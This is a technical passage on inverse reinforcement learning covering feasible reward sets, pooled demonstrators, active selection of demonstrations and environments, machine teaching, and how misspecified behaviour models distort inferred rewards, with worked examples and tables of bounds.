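Under every feasible reward, the mixture falls short by at most $t$, because returns are linear in the occupancy measure. Replacing the mixture with the ideal policy changes the return by at most the distance between them, because no reward exceeds 1. If the two differ in where they spend 5% of their time, the distance is 0.1, and adding an average tolerance of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.15. Half the distance is enough because both measures sum to one, which lowers the bound to 0.10.

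The second bound is for groups in which nobody is close to the ideal policy but the members know different things. Take a reward $\tilde r$ under which the ideal policy loses more than $\delta$. To exclude it, the theorem needs a demonstrator $k$ and a reference reward $r'$ under which the ideal policy is optimal. Demonstrator $k$'s shortfall under $r'$ must be between $t_k-\delta$ and $t_k$, so the declared tolerance has to be tight. The ideal policy's lead over demonstrator $k$ must also be larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$. The demonstrator's shortfall under $\tilde r$ is then

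$$\underbrace{J^*(\tilde r)-\langle d^\star,\tilde r\rangle}_{>\ \delta}\ +\ \underbrace{\langle d^\star-d^k,\tilde r\rangle}_{>\ t_k-\delta}\ >\ t_k ,$$

which violates the constraint. If the demonstrators exclude every such $\tilde r$ in this way, the gap is at most $\delta$.

The premise of this guarantee is very hard to satisfy, although Kim and colleagues present it as requiring coverage but not a near-optimal demonstrator. Suppose the ideal policy in the three-action task always plays the first action, and consider the reward $(0.3,0.3,0.4)$. No policy loses more than 0.1 under this reward, so it fits any number of demonstrators with tolerances of 0.1 or more, whatever they do. The ideal policy loses 0.1, so the gap is at least 0.1. The rewards $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ and $(0.3,0.4,0.3)$ also fit, and every policy has a worst regret of at least 0.067 across the three. Upper limits on shortfalls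 always admit rewards under which all policies perform almost equally well. A small gap therefore usually requires at least one demonstrator with a small tolerance, even if the group covers everything.

### Where fitting a single reward goes wrong

With an intersection, bad demonstrators can't outweigh a good one, as they can when a method fits one reward to the pooled data. Kim and colleagues prove this with two small examples in which the closeness bound is arbitrarily small but the fitted reward is badly wrong.

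Adding bad demonstrators can mislead the maximum-entropy estimator. Suppose a task has two actions, and the first is better. One good demonstrator plays the first action 90% of the time and has a tolerance of 0.1. Many bad demonstrators always play the second and have a tolerance of 1, which is too loose to constrain the reward. The good demonstrator alone ensures that every feasible reward makes the second action at most 0.11 better than the first. But the maximum-entropy estimator adds up the log-likelihoods of all the demonstrators, modelling each one as more or less random according to its declared tolerance. If the model treats the good demonstrator's choices as ten times as sensitive to reward as the others', 24 bad demonstrators are enough to make the fitted reward of the second action at least 0.5 higher than that of the first. More of them can push the error towards 1.

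The bad demonstrators in this example don't fit the estimator's behaviour model. They never play the better action, while a noisy but well-meaning agent would play it at least half the time. The example shows the danger of trusting that model when some demonstrators are systematically wrong. A method that estimated each demonstrator's reliability from the data, instead of fixing it in advance, might do better.

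The example for ranking methods, which learn from comparisons between demonstrators, has three actions. A good demonstrator plays the first action, two mediocre ones almost always play the second, and a bad one plays the third. The data consist of three comparisons, in which each of the other demonstrators beats the bad one. Two of these comparisons favor the second action and only one favors the first, so the most likely reward is $(0,1,0)$, and the optimal policy for that reward loses a full point of true reward. The feasible-set method avoids this mistake because it is given the good demonstrator's tolerance of zero, whereas the ranking method has no comparison between the good demonstrator and either mediocre one. Adding those two comparisons would move all the reward to the first action.

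### Selecting a reward by its lead over a baseline

The intersection still contains the constant reward, so Kim and colleagues need a rule for picking one of its members. They take a baseline policy that is clearly worse than the demonstrators, such as acting at random, and choose the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of it:

$$\hat r\in\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal F}\ \langle \bar d-d^{\text{base}},\,r\rangle ,$$

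where $\bar d$ is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure. This is a linear program, and it excludes any reward that values the demonstrators and the baseline equally if a better one exists.

The rule is a heuristic and does not make a minimax choice, because its objective depends on neither the application nor the loss that $\hat r$ would cause if another feasible reward were the target. In the building with two doors, suppose the expert always opens door A and the baseline opens each door half the time. The expert then scores half a point more than the baseline whether the reward is one point for opening door A or one point for being in room X. The rule can therefore return either reward, although after the rewiring door A is the better choice under the first and door B under the second.

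Kim and colleagues suggest two further ways to narrow the set. One is to require that actions no demonstrator takes be worse than the best action by some margin. This discourages a planner from trying unfamiliar actions, but it could exclude the target if an untried action is good. The other is to use known performance gaps between demonstrators, such as the first beating the second by at least 0.2. These gaps add up along a chain of comparisons, and any positive gap excludes the constant reward.

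They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent from one cell to another. The ideal policy knows where every portal leads. They recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, set every tolerance to 0.1, and averaged over 20 random maps. The error is the ideal policy's shortfall under the learned reward:

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
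|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal more than the last | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The fall from 0.389 to 0.043 in the second group is the more interesting result, because individual quality stays fixed and only coverage grows. However, a constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, because the ideal policy has no shortfall under it. The selection rule is designed to avoid such rewards, but the measure doesn't show how well a planner would do with the learned reward. It also covers only the selected reward, so it doesn't test the bounds on the whole set.

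The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to a set of five tools, such as add and multiply. Each of five demonstrators knew only one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever a problem needed another. Kim and colleagues trained the model to score responses and measured how often it scored the correct response above one with a single wrong tool. This win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702 across all numbers of demonstrators. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, worse than guessing, because most of its training data consisted of placeholders.

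The baseline in this experiment was a response of only placeholders. The selection rule therefore rewards whatever distinguishes a correct tool call from a placeholder, a contrast that was not available to maximum entropy. Neither experiment separates the effect of the intersection from that of the baseline.

### What a second environment adds

More demonstrators in one environment cannot resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for opening doors A and B, and $x$ and $y$ the rewards for being in rooms X and Y. In the original building, behaviour depends only on

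$$(a+x)-(b+y).$$

After the rewiring, the right decision depends on $(a+y)-(b+x)$. Enough demonstrations by an entropy-regularised expert in the rewired building would reveal this second difference and reduce the worst-case loss from half a point to zero.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* generalizes this to rewards that are linear in known features. The differences in feature totals between paths through an environment span a subspace of the possible reward weights. Changing the weights at right angles to that subspace doesn't affect any comparison between paths, so no feedback from that environment can reveal the change. If a second environment has differences in a direction outside that subspace, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from the first environment but fails in the second.

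Within one environment, the best type of feedback depends on how many queries are available. With five queries of each type in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the set most, because each one implies that many alternatives are no better. With unlimited queries, comparisons leave the smallest set, because they can rank any two paths, while a demonstration compares only paths that start in the same state.

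### Choosing the next demonstration

If the analyst can choose the next query, the minimax approach is to pick the query that leaves the smallest uninformativeness after its least helpful answer. Finding that query exactly requires solving a minimax problem for every possible answer to every query. In one idealised setting, simple bisection gives the minimax choice.

Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who brings the same private reward $\theta^\star(s)$ to many tasks. Each task adds a known reward, and the person acts optimally for the sum. An agent that can design the tasks can build an environment where each state offers two actions, staying forever or moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. The person stays in state $s$ only if $\theta^\star(s)$ plus the added reward is at least zero. The agent can therefore set the added rewards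 so that each demonstration halves the interval of possible values in every state at once. Starting from values between $-1$ and 1, seven demonstrations bring the error in every state below 0.01, however many states there are. The method requires a perfectly optimal person, free choice of tasks, and demonstrations that reveal the full occupancy measure.

When the tasks arrive in an arbitrary order, the agent can't expect to identify the reward, but it can limit its mistakes. Amin and colleagues' algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts optimally for its centre. If the loss exceeds $\epsilon$, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the agent discards the half of the ellipsoid that contradicts it. With $d$ unknown reward values, the number of mistakes is at most

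$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

For $d=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 1,070. Amin and colleagues also prove that on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes are unavoidable in the worst case. If the same task repeats, the agent learns nothing new about the reward but makes no further mistakes.

A robotics laboratory can't design arbitrary tasks, but it may be able to change an object's weight or the friction of a surface. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose from a finite list of dynamics before each batch of demonstrations. For each option, the method computes how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a change in the reward in each direction. Demonstrations under those dynamics can't reveal changes that produce no response, such as shaping. The method picks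 the dynamics that would add the most information relative to what the learner already has. After many demonstrations in the original building, it would choose the rewired one.

The guarantee concerns the largest regret, including the entropy term, over all the dynamics on the list. After $n$ rounds with $m$ trajectories each, it is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward dimensions that the listed dynamics can reveal together, and $d_\star$ is an effective dimension that equals $\lambda d_U$ when transitions are deterministic. The length of the list doesn't appear. For a learner that simply cycles through the list, the corresponding bound has the length of the list in place of $d_U$, so with 100 dynamics and ten dimensions it is ten times as large. For dynamics that are not on the list, the bound has an extra term for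 directions that no listed dynamics reveal, and more data can't reduce that term.

The theorem requires a warm-up in which the learner cycles through the list. The warm-up's length grows with the list and depends on the unknown reward, so the learner cannot calculate it. In practice, skipping the warm-up worked better. With 100 random mazes, the rule alone needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that cycling reached after 100 trajectories. The rule often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that the reachable cells are all worth the same. When all the dynamics on the list revealed the same information, choosing between them did not help.

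The query can also be the state where a demonstration starts. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a policy whose regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For each action in each state, they ask whether it is better than the current policy's choice, and whether the difference is at least $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. They then start the demonstration where they expect to learn most about the answers. They make no queries about uncertain rewards that can't affect the policy.

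Bajgar and colleagues' rule avoids a problem with an earlier rule by Kweon and colleagues (2023), which queries where the expert's next actions are hardest to predict. In a grid with a jail that nobody can leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert picks among them at random. The earlier rule queried the jail every time, which yielded nothing useful, while Bajgar and colleagues' rule found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

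They prove that as long as no policy meets the target, some state offers at least a minimum expected amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the expected number of queries is finite too. With the largest possible initial uncertainty, their bound is

$$\frac{4\log 3\;S^2A^3(A-1)^4}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. For 100 states, four actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is about 1.5 trillion. In an experiment on a 10 by 10 grid, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the target of $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$ after about 50 queries. The probability in the guarantee is a posterior probability, so unlike a worst-case bound it depends on the prior.

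The guarantees rest on quite different assumptions:

| Method | Agent chooses | Assumed expert and knowledge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, designed tasks | environment and added reward | optimal expert, full occupancy measure | reward error $\epsilon$ after order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations |
| Amin and colleagues, arbitrary tasks | only its own policy | as above, and the person reports losses above $\epsilon$ | order $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes |
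| Villin and colleagues | dynamics from a list | entropy-regularised expert with known $\lambda$, bounded linear reward | largest regret of order $d_\star d_U/(nm)$ after the warm-up |
| Bajgar and colleagues | starting state | Ramachandran and Amir's model with known $\beta$, known dynamics, a prior | regret below $\epsilon$ with posterior probability $1-\delta$, after a finite expected number of queries |

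### A teacher who knows the reward

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the target looks for the smallest set of feedback that will convey it to a learner. The 2026 machine-teaching paper treats this as a covering problem. Its algorithm, HSCOT, lists every distinct constraint that feedback in any training environment could produce. It then picks environments one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the most constraints not yet covered. Finally, it picks individual demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops within those environments in the same way.

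The experiments used two families of 50 small grids and kept 20% for testing. The grids in each family shared a reward but had different layouts. When HSCOT selected the queries, a maximum-margin learner had zero regret on the test grids in one family and close to zero in the other, for every type of feedback. Spreading the same number of queries at random over the environments led to clearly higher regret and covered only a small fraction of the constraints. Demonstrations from four or five well-chosen grids were enough in the first family, while emergency stops in the second required about twelve grids.

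HSCOT's teacher uses the target reward to work out which constraints each query would produce, so HSCOT cannot replace the active methods when nobody can write the reward down. It is better suited to helping a designer convey a known objective to a learner, or to serving as a benchmark for how few queries an active learner might need. The paper gives no regret bound for new environments and assumes they come from the same distribution as the training ones. Even after perfect teaching, a new layout could cause a loss if its paths differ in a direction that no training layout contains.

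## When the assumed behaviour model is wrong

Every worst-case bound so far assumes that the target reward lies in the feasible set, an assumption Lazzati and Metelli state openly. If the behaviour model is wrong, the set may exclude the target, and the calculation can still finish without any sign of the error.

Suppose the candidate rewards are again $r^{(1)}=(1,0,0)$ and $r^{(2)}=(0.9,1,0)$, the demonstrator always plays the first action, and the analyst sets a tolerance of 0.05. The demonstrator's shortfall is zero under $r^{(1)}$ and 0.1 under $r^{(2)}$, so only $r^{(1)}$ is kept. The robust policy then always plays the first action, and its computed worst-case loss is zero. If the target is $r^{(2)}$, this policy loses 0.1. A tolerance of 0.1 would have kept both rewards and given a policy that loses at most 0.091, so the mistake hardly changes the loss, but it leads the analyst to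 believe there is none.

The loss can be much larger in a new environment. Suppose a demonstrator passes through a side room in 1% of runs and always picks the first of two actions there, although the second is worth one point more. This loses only 0.01 points per run on average. An analyst who assumes the demonstrator is exactly optimal will infer that the first action is at least as good as the second. If the agent later starts in the side room and takes the first action, its actual regret is one point, although its computed worst-case regret is zero.

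### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats a behaviour model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The learner assumes the function $f$, but the demonstrator follows a different function $g$. The learner sees the policy $g(r^\star)$, where $r^\star$ is the true reward, and infers a reward $\hat r$ with $f(\hat r)=g(r^\star)$. The error in the model is harmless if $\hat r$ is always equivalent to $r^\star$, which can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

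| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none |
| Ramachandran and Amir | any, if the demonstrator plays every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong $\beta$ |
| Entropy-regularised | a wrong $\lambda$, and others with no simple description | a wrong $\lambda$ |

A wrong $\lambda$ only rescales the learned reward, because the policy depends on the reward only through $r/\lambda$. For the expert who plays three actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, $\lambda=0.1$ implies that the first action is worth 0.208 more than each of the others, and $\lambda=0.2$ implies 0.416. The ranking is the same, but an analyst's estimate of the difference could be wrong by a factor of two.

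The optimal model fails the stricter test even when it is correct, because it leaves the ranking ambiguous. It fails the less strict test because the inferred set of best actions changes whenever the demonstrator takes a different set of actions.

### The theorem on tolerable errors

In 2024, Skalse and Abate replaced equivalence with a distance $d$ between rewards. They call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

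1. If $f(r_1)=g(r_2)$, then $d(r_1,r_2)\le\epsilon$.
2. If $f(r_1)=f(r_2)$, then $d(r_1,r_2)\le\epsilon$.
3. Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too.
4. The functions $f$ and $g$ differ.

The first condition bounds the error under the wrong model, and the second bounds it under the right one. The third rules out observed behaviour that is impossible under the learner's model.

Their main theorem applies when $f(r_1)=f(r_2)$ implies $d(r_1,r_2)=0$. In that case $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g\ne f$ if and only if some function $t$ from rewards to rewards satisfies

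$$g(r)=f(t(r))\quad\text{and}\quad d(r,t(r))\le\epsilon\qquad\text{for every } r .$$

For one direction of the proof, suppose such a $t$ exists and $f(r_1)=g(r_2)$. Then $f(r_1)=f(t(r_2))$, so $d(r_1,t(r_2))=0$, and the triangle inequality gives $d(r_1,r_2)\le\epsilon$. The second condition holds by assumption, and the third holds because $f(t(r))=g(r)$. For the other direction, by the third condition, we can choose a reward $t(r)$ for each $r$ such that $f(t(r))=g(r)$. The first condition then gives $d(r,t(r))\le\epsilon$.

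The theorem means that a model is robust to exactly those demonstrators who behave as it predicts for a slightly different reward. This includes someone who is a little confused about the goal, but it covers other kinds of mistakes only if a nearby reward would explain them.

For $d$, Skalse and Abate mostly use the STARC distance. They replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping or by redistributing reward among next states, scale the results to length one, and take half the Euclidean distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For small $\epsilon$, the theorem allows changes to the reward of up to about $2\epsilon$ times the size of its smallest equivalent, not counting changes that preserve the ranking. The 2024 conference paper gives about $\epsilon$ because it drops the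 factor of one half in the distance. The longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the correct figure.

A large STARC distance does not always mean a large loss. The rewards $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.9,1,0)$ are 0.54 apart, yet planning with the first when the second is the target loses only 0.1. The distance is large because it also accounts for switches between other policies. For example, switching from the second action to the third leaves the first reward unchanged but lowers the second reward by 1.

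### How small errors can produce large ones

Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator whose policy is always within a small distance $\delta$ of what the model predicts. They prove that the learned reward is guaranteed to be within $\epsilon$ of the target if and only if the model always maps rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart to policies more than $\delta$ apart. No continuous behaviour model, including both noisy models, has this property for any $\epsilon<1$ and $\delta>0$.

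The proof uses demonstrators who are nearly indifferent between the actions. With $\lambda=0.1$, a demonstrator with reward $(0.001,0,0)$ chooses the first action 33.6% of the time, and one with the opposite reward $(0,0.001,0.001)$ chooses it 33.1% of the time. A deviation of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which is the largest possible STARC error. In the original task, however, confusing the two rewards loses at most 0.001 in reward, so this case matters little to an analyst who measures regret in absolute terms.

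Requiring a minimum reward length after removing shaping, together with an upper bound on the rewards, would help. A minimum length before removing shaping does not help, because $(0.501,0.5,0.5)$ is long but nearly constant. Under the first two requirements, the noisy models map a closed, bounded set of rewards one-to-one onto policies, so the inverse map is continuous and a small enough deviation causes only a small error. The analyst would have to know that the demonstrator is not almost indifferent.

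Errors in the discount factor are more worrying, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate show that for any two different discount factors, however close, the distance between the learned reward and the target can be 0.5 or more. In their example, an agent can go from a start state to a final state directly or through a middle state. If the reward for the first leg of the detour rises by 90 points and the reward for the second falls by 100, the changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.90, so the behaviour stays the same. At 0.91, the changes make the detour worth one point less.

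This construction needs large rewards that nearly cancel. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, raising the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.91 increases any policy's return by at most 1.11, while the maximum return is about 11. A demonstrator's shortfall therefore changes by at most 1.11, and adding 1.11 to the tolerance keeps the target in the set.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors in the dynamics, using rewards that depend on the next state. For bounded rewards of the form $r(s,a)$ and a task with $H$ steps, misplacing a share $\eta$ of the probability in each transition changes the shortfall by at most $H(H-1)\eta$. With five steps and an error of 1%, the bound is 0.2.

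According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed that in tasks with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the behaviour model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters. But in 2021 experiments cited by Skalse and Abate, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that reducing the behaviour model's misspecification also reduced the error in the reward.

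Villin and colleagues later bounded the learner's regret for entropy-regularised experts in several environments, assuming that the expert acts as the model predicts for a reward near the target. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows this kind of error. The regret is at most of the order of the usual estimation error plus the expert's own regret under the target, and more data cannot remove the second term. If only $\lambda$ is wrong, this term grows with the square of the relative error in $1/\lambda$.

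The two rewards count as "near" only if the distance between their parameters is at most $\lambda/(B\,H(H+1))$, where $B$ bounds the size of the features. With the values from Villin and colleagues' experiments ($H=100$ steps, $\lambda=0.05$ and $B=1$), the limit is about 0.000005. The theorem shows how errors propagate, but with so small a limit it gives no assurance about human demonstrators.

### Setting the tolerance

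Raising the tolerance makes the feasible set more likely to contain the target, but it can never lower the uninformativeness.

In the side room, a tolerance of $t$ allows the second action to be better than the first by up to $100t$ points, because the demonstrator's choice there affects only 1% of runs. For $t\le0.01$, the smallest worst-case regret for an agent that starts in the side room is $100t/(1+100t)$:

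| Declared tolerance | How much better the second action could be | Uninformativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 or more | 1 | 0.50 |

Only the last row is valid for this demonstrator, whose true shortfall is 0.01. An analyst can't tell this from the demonstrations alone, because the shortfall depends on the unknown target. The analyst could test the demonstrator on tasks with known scores, but would have to assume that the demonstrator performs as well on the real task.

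It is often easier to start from the loss the analyst can accept and calculate the largest shortfall for which the guarantee holds. For a loss of 0.1 in the side room, that shortfall is 0.0011. The analyst must then judge whether the demonstrator is plausibly that good. With several demonstrators, a tolerance that is too small for just one of them is enough to exclude the target.

### Empty and non-empty sets

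If no reward satisfies all the constraints, at least one assumption is false or an estimate is inaccurate. The fault could lie in the behaviour model, a tolerance, the bounds on the reward, the dynamics or a mislabelled comparison. To measure the conflict, the analyst can relax every constraint by the same amount and find the smallest amount that allows some reward to satisfy them all.

Suppose a person says that the first action beats the second by at least 0.5, that the second beats the third by at least 0.5, and that the third is at least as good as the first. Adding the three statements gives $0\ge1$, and the smallest equal relaxation that makes them consistent is a third of a point each. So at least one statement is wrong by a third of a point or more, whatever the target is. The error may be larger, so relaxing the constraints by only this amount does not guarantee that the set contains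 the target.

Upper limits on shortfall never rule out every reward, because a constant reward satisfies them all. Contradictory evidence can therefore shrink the set of remaining rewards and make the answer look more certain. Suppose each of three demonstrators always plays a different action, and the analyst declares all three optimal. Only constant rewards remain, so the analyst computes that every action is worth the same, with a worst-case error of zero. If the target is $(1,0,0)$, the estimate of $r_1-r_2$ is off by 1.

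The analyst can detect this with the linear program that Kim and colleagues use to select a reward, by finding the largest lead over a poor baseline that any feasible reward gives the demonstrators. If that lead is tiny even though the demonstrators clearly care about the outcome, some of the tolerances are probably too small. If independent evidence supports a minimum lead, the analyst can add it as a constraint, and the conflict will then show up as an empty feasible set.

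The noisy models are also hard to refute. In a single environment, any policy that gives every action some probability fits the entropy-regularised model exactly for some reward, unless the rewards are bounded. Data from several environments can refute the model. Suppose an expert prefers the first action to the second 80% of the time when offered only those two, and the second to the third 80% of the time. Under the model, the odds multiply, so the expert should prefer the first to the third 94% of the time. If the observed figure is 60%, no reward fits all three choices.

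Even a non-empty set that passes such tests may exclude the target, as it did in the two-reward example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* likewise points out that a single reward learned under a wrong model is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. If it is not, more data bring the estimate closer to the wrong reward.

### Held-out behaviour and several models

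Testing predictions on held-out demonstrations can expose a model that predicts behaviour badly. But if the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, a model that treats the mistake as optimal predicts it perfectly. Demonstrations from a changed environment give a stronger test. Suppose an expert opens door A, which leads to room X. If the building is then changed so that door B leads to room X, and the expert switches to door B, a reward for opening door A cannot fully explain the expert's behaviour.

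An analyst who doubts the model can instead combine the feasible sets of several models and minimise the worst loss over their union. The guarantee then holds if at least one of the models is right. Intersecting the sets would require all of them to be right. For a return difference, the calculation stays simple, because the analyst needs only the lowest and highest values across the models. For the expert who plays 80%, 10% and 10%, with rewards between 0 and 1, the estimates of $r_1-r_2$ are:

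| Assumption | Possible values | Robust estimate | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-regularised, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Entropy-regularised, $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.21 to 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Near-optimal, $t=0.1$ | $-0.125$ to 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Any of these | $-0.125$ to 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Nearly all the precision in the first row comes from the behaviour model. Without that model, the same data do not even establish that the first action is better than the second.

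An analyst who only wants to imitate the expert may not need a behaviour model. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) covers even experts whose policy the learner cannot represent, but it still assumes that the target reward belongs to a known class.

*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples instead of assuming it. This requires demonstrators whose rewards are already known, and the learned link is reliable only to the extent that they resemble the new demonstrator. Behaviour alone is not enough to learn the link. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that learning the reward and the behaviour model together from one stream of behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations, always admits degenerate solutions. For example, an agent that maximises a reward behaves in every environment exactly like one that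 minimises its negative, so no amount of held-out behaviour can distinguish them.
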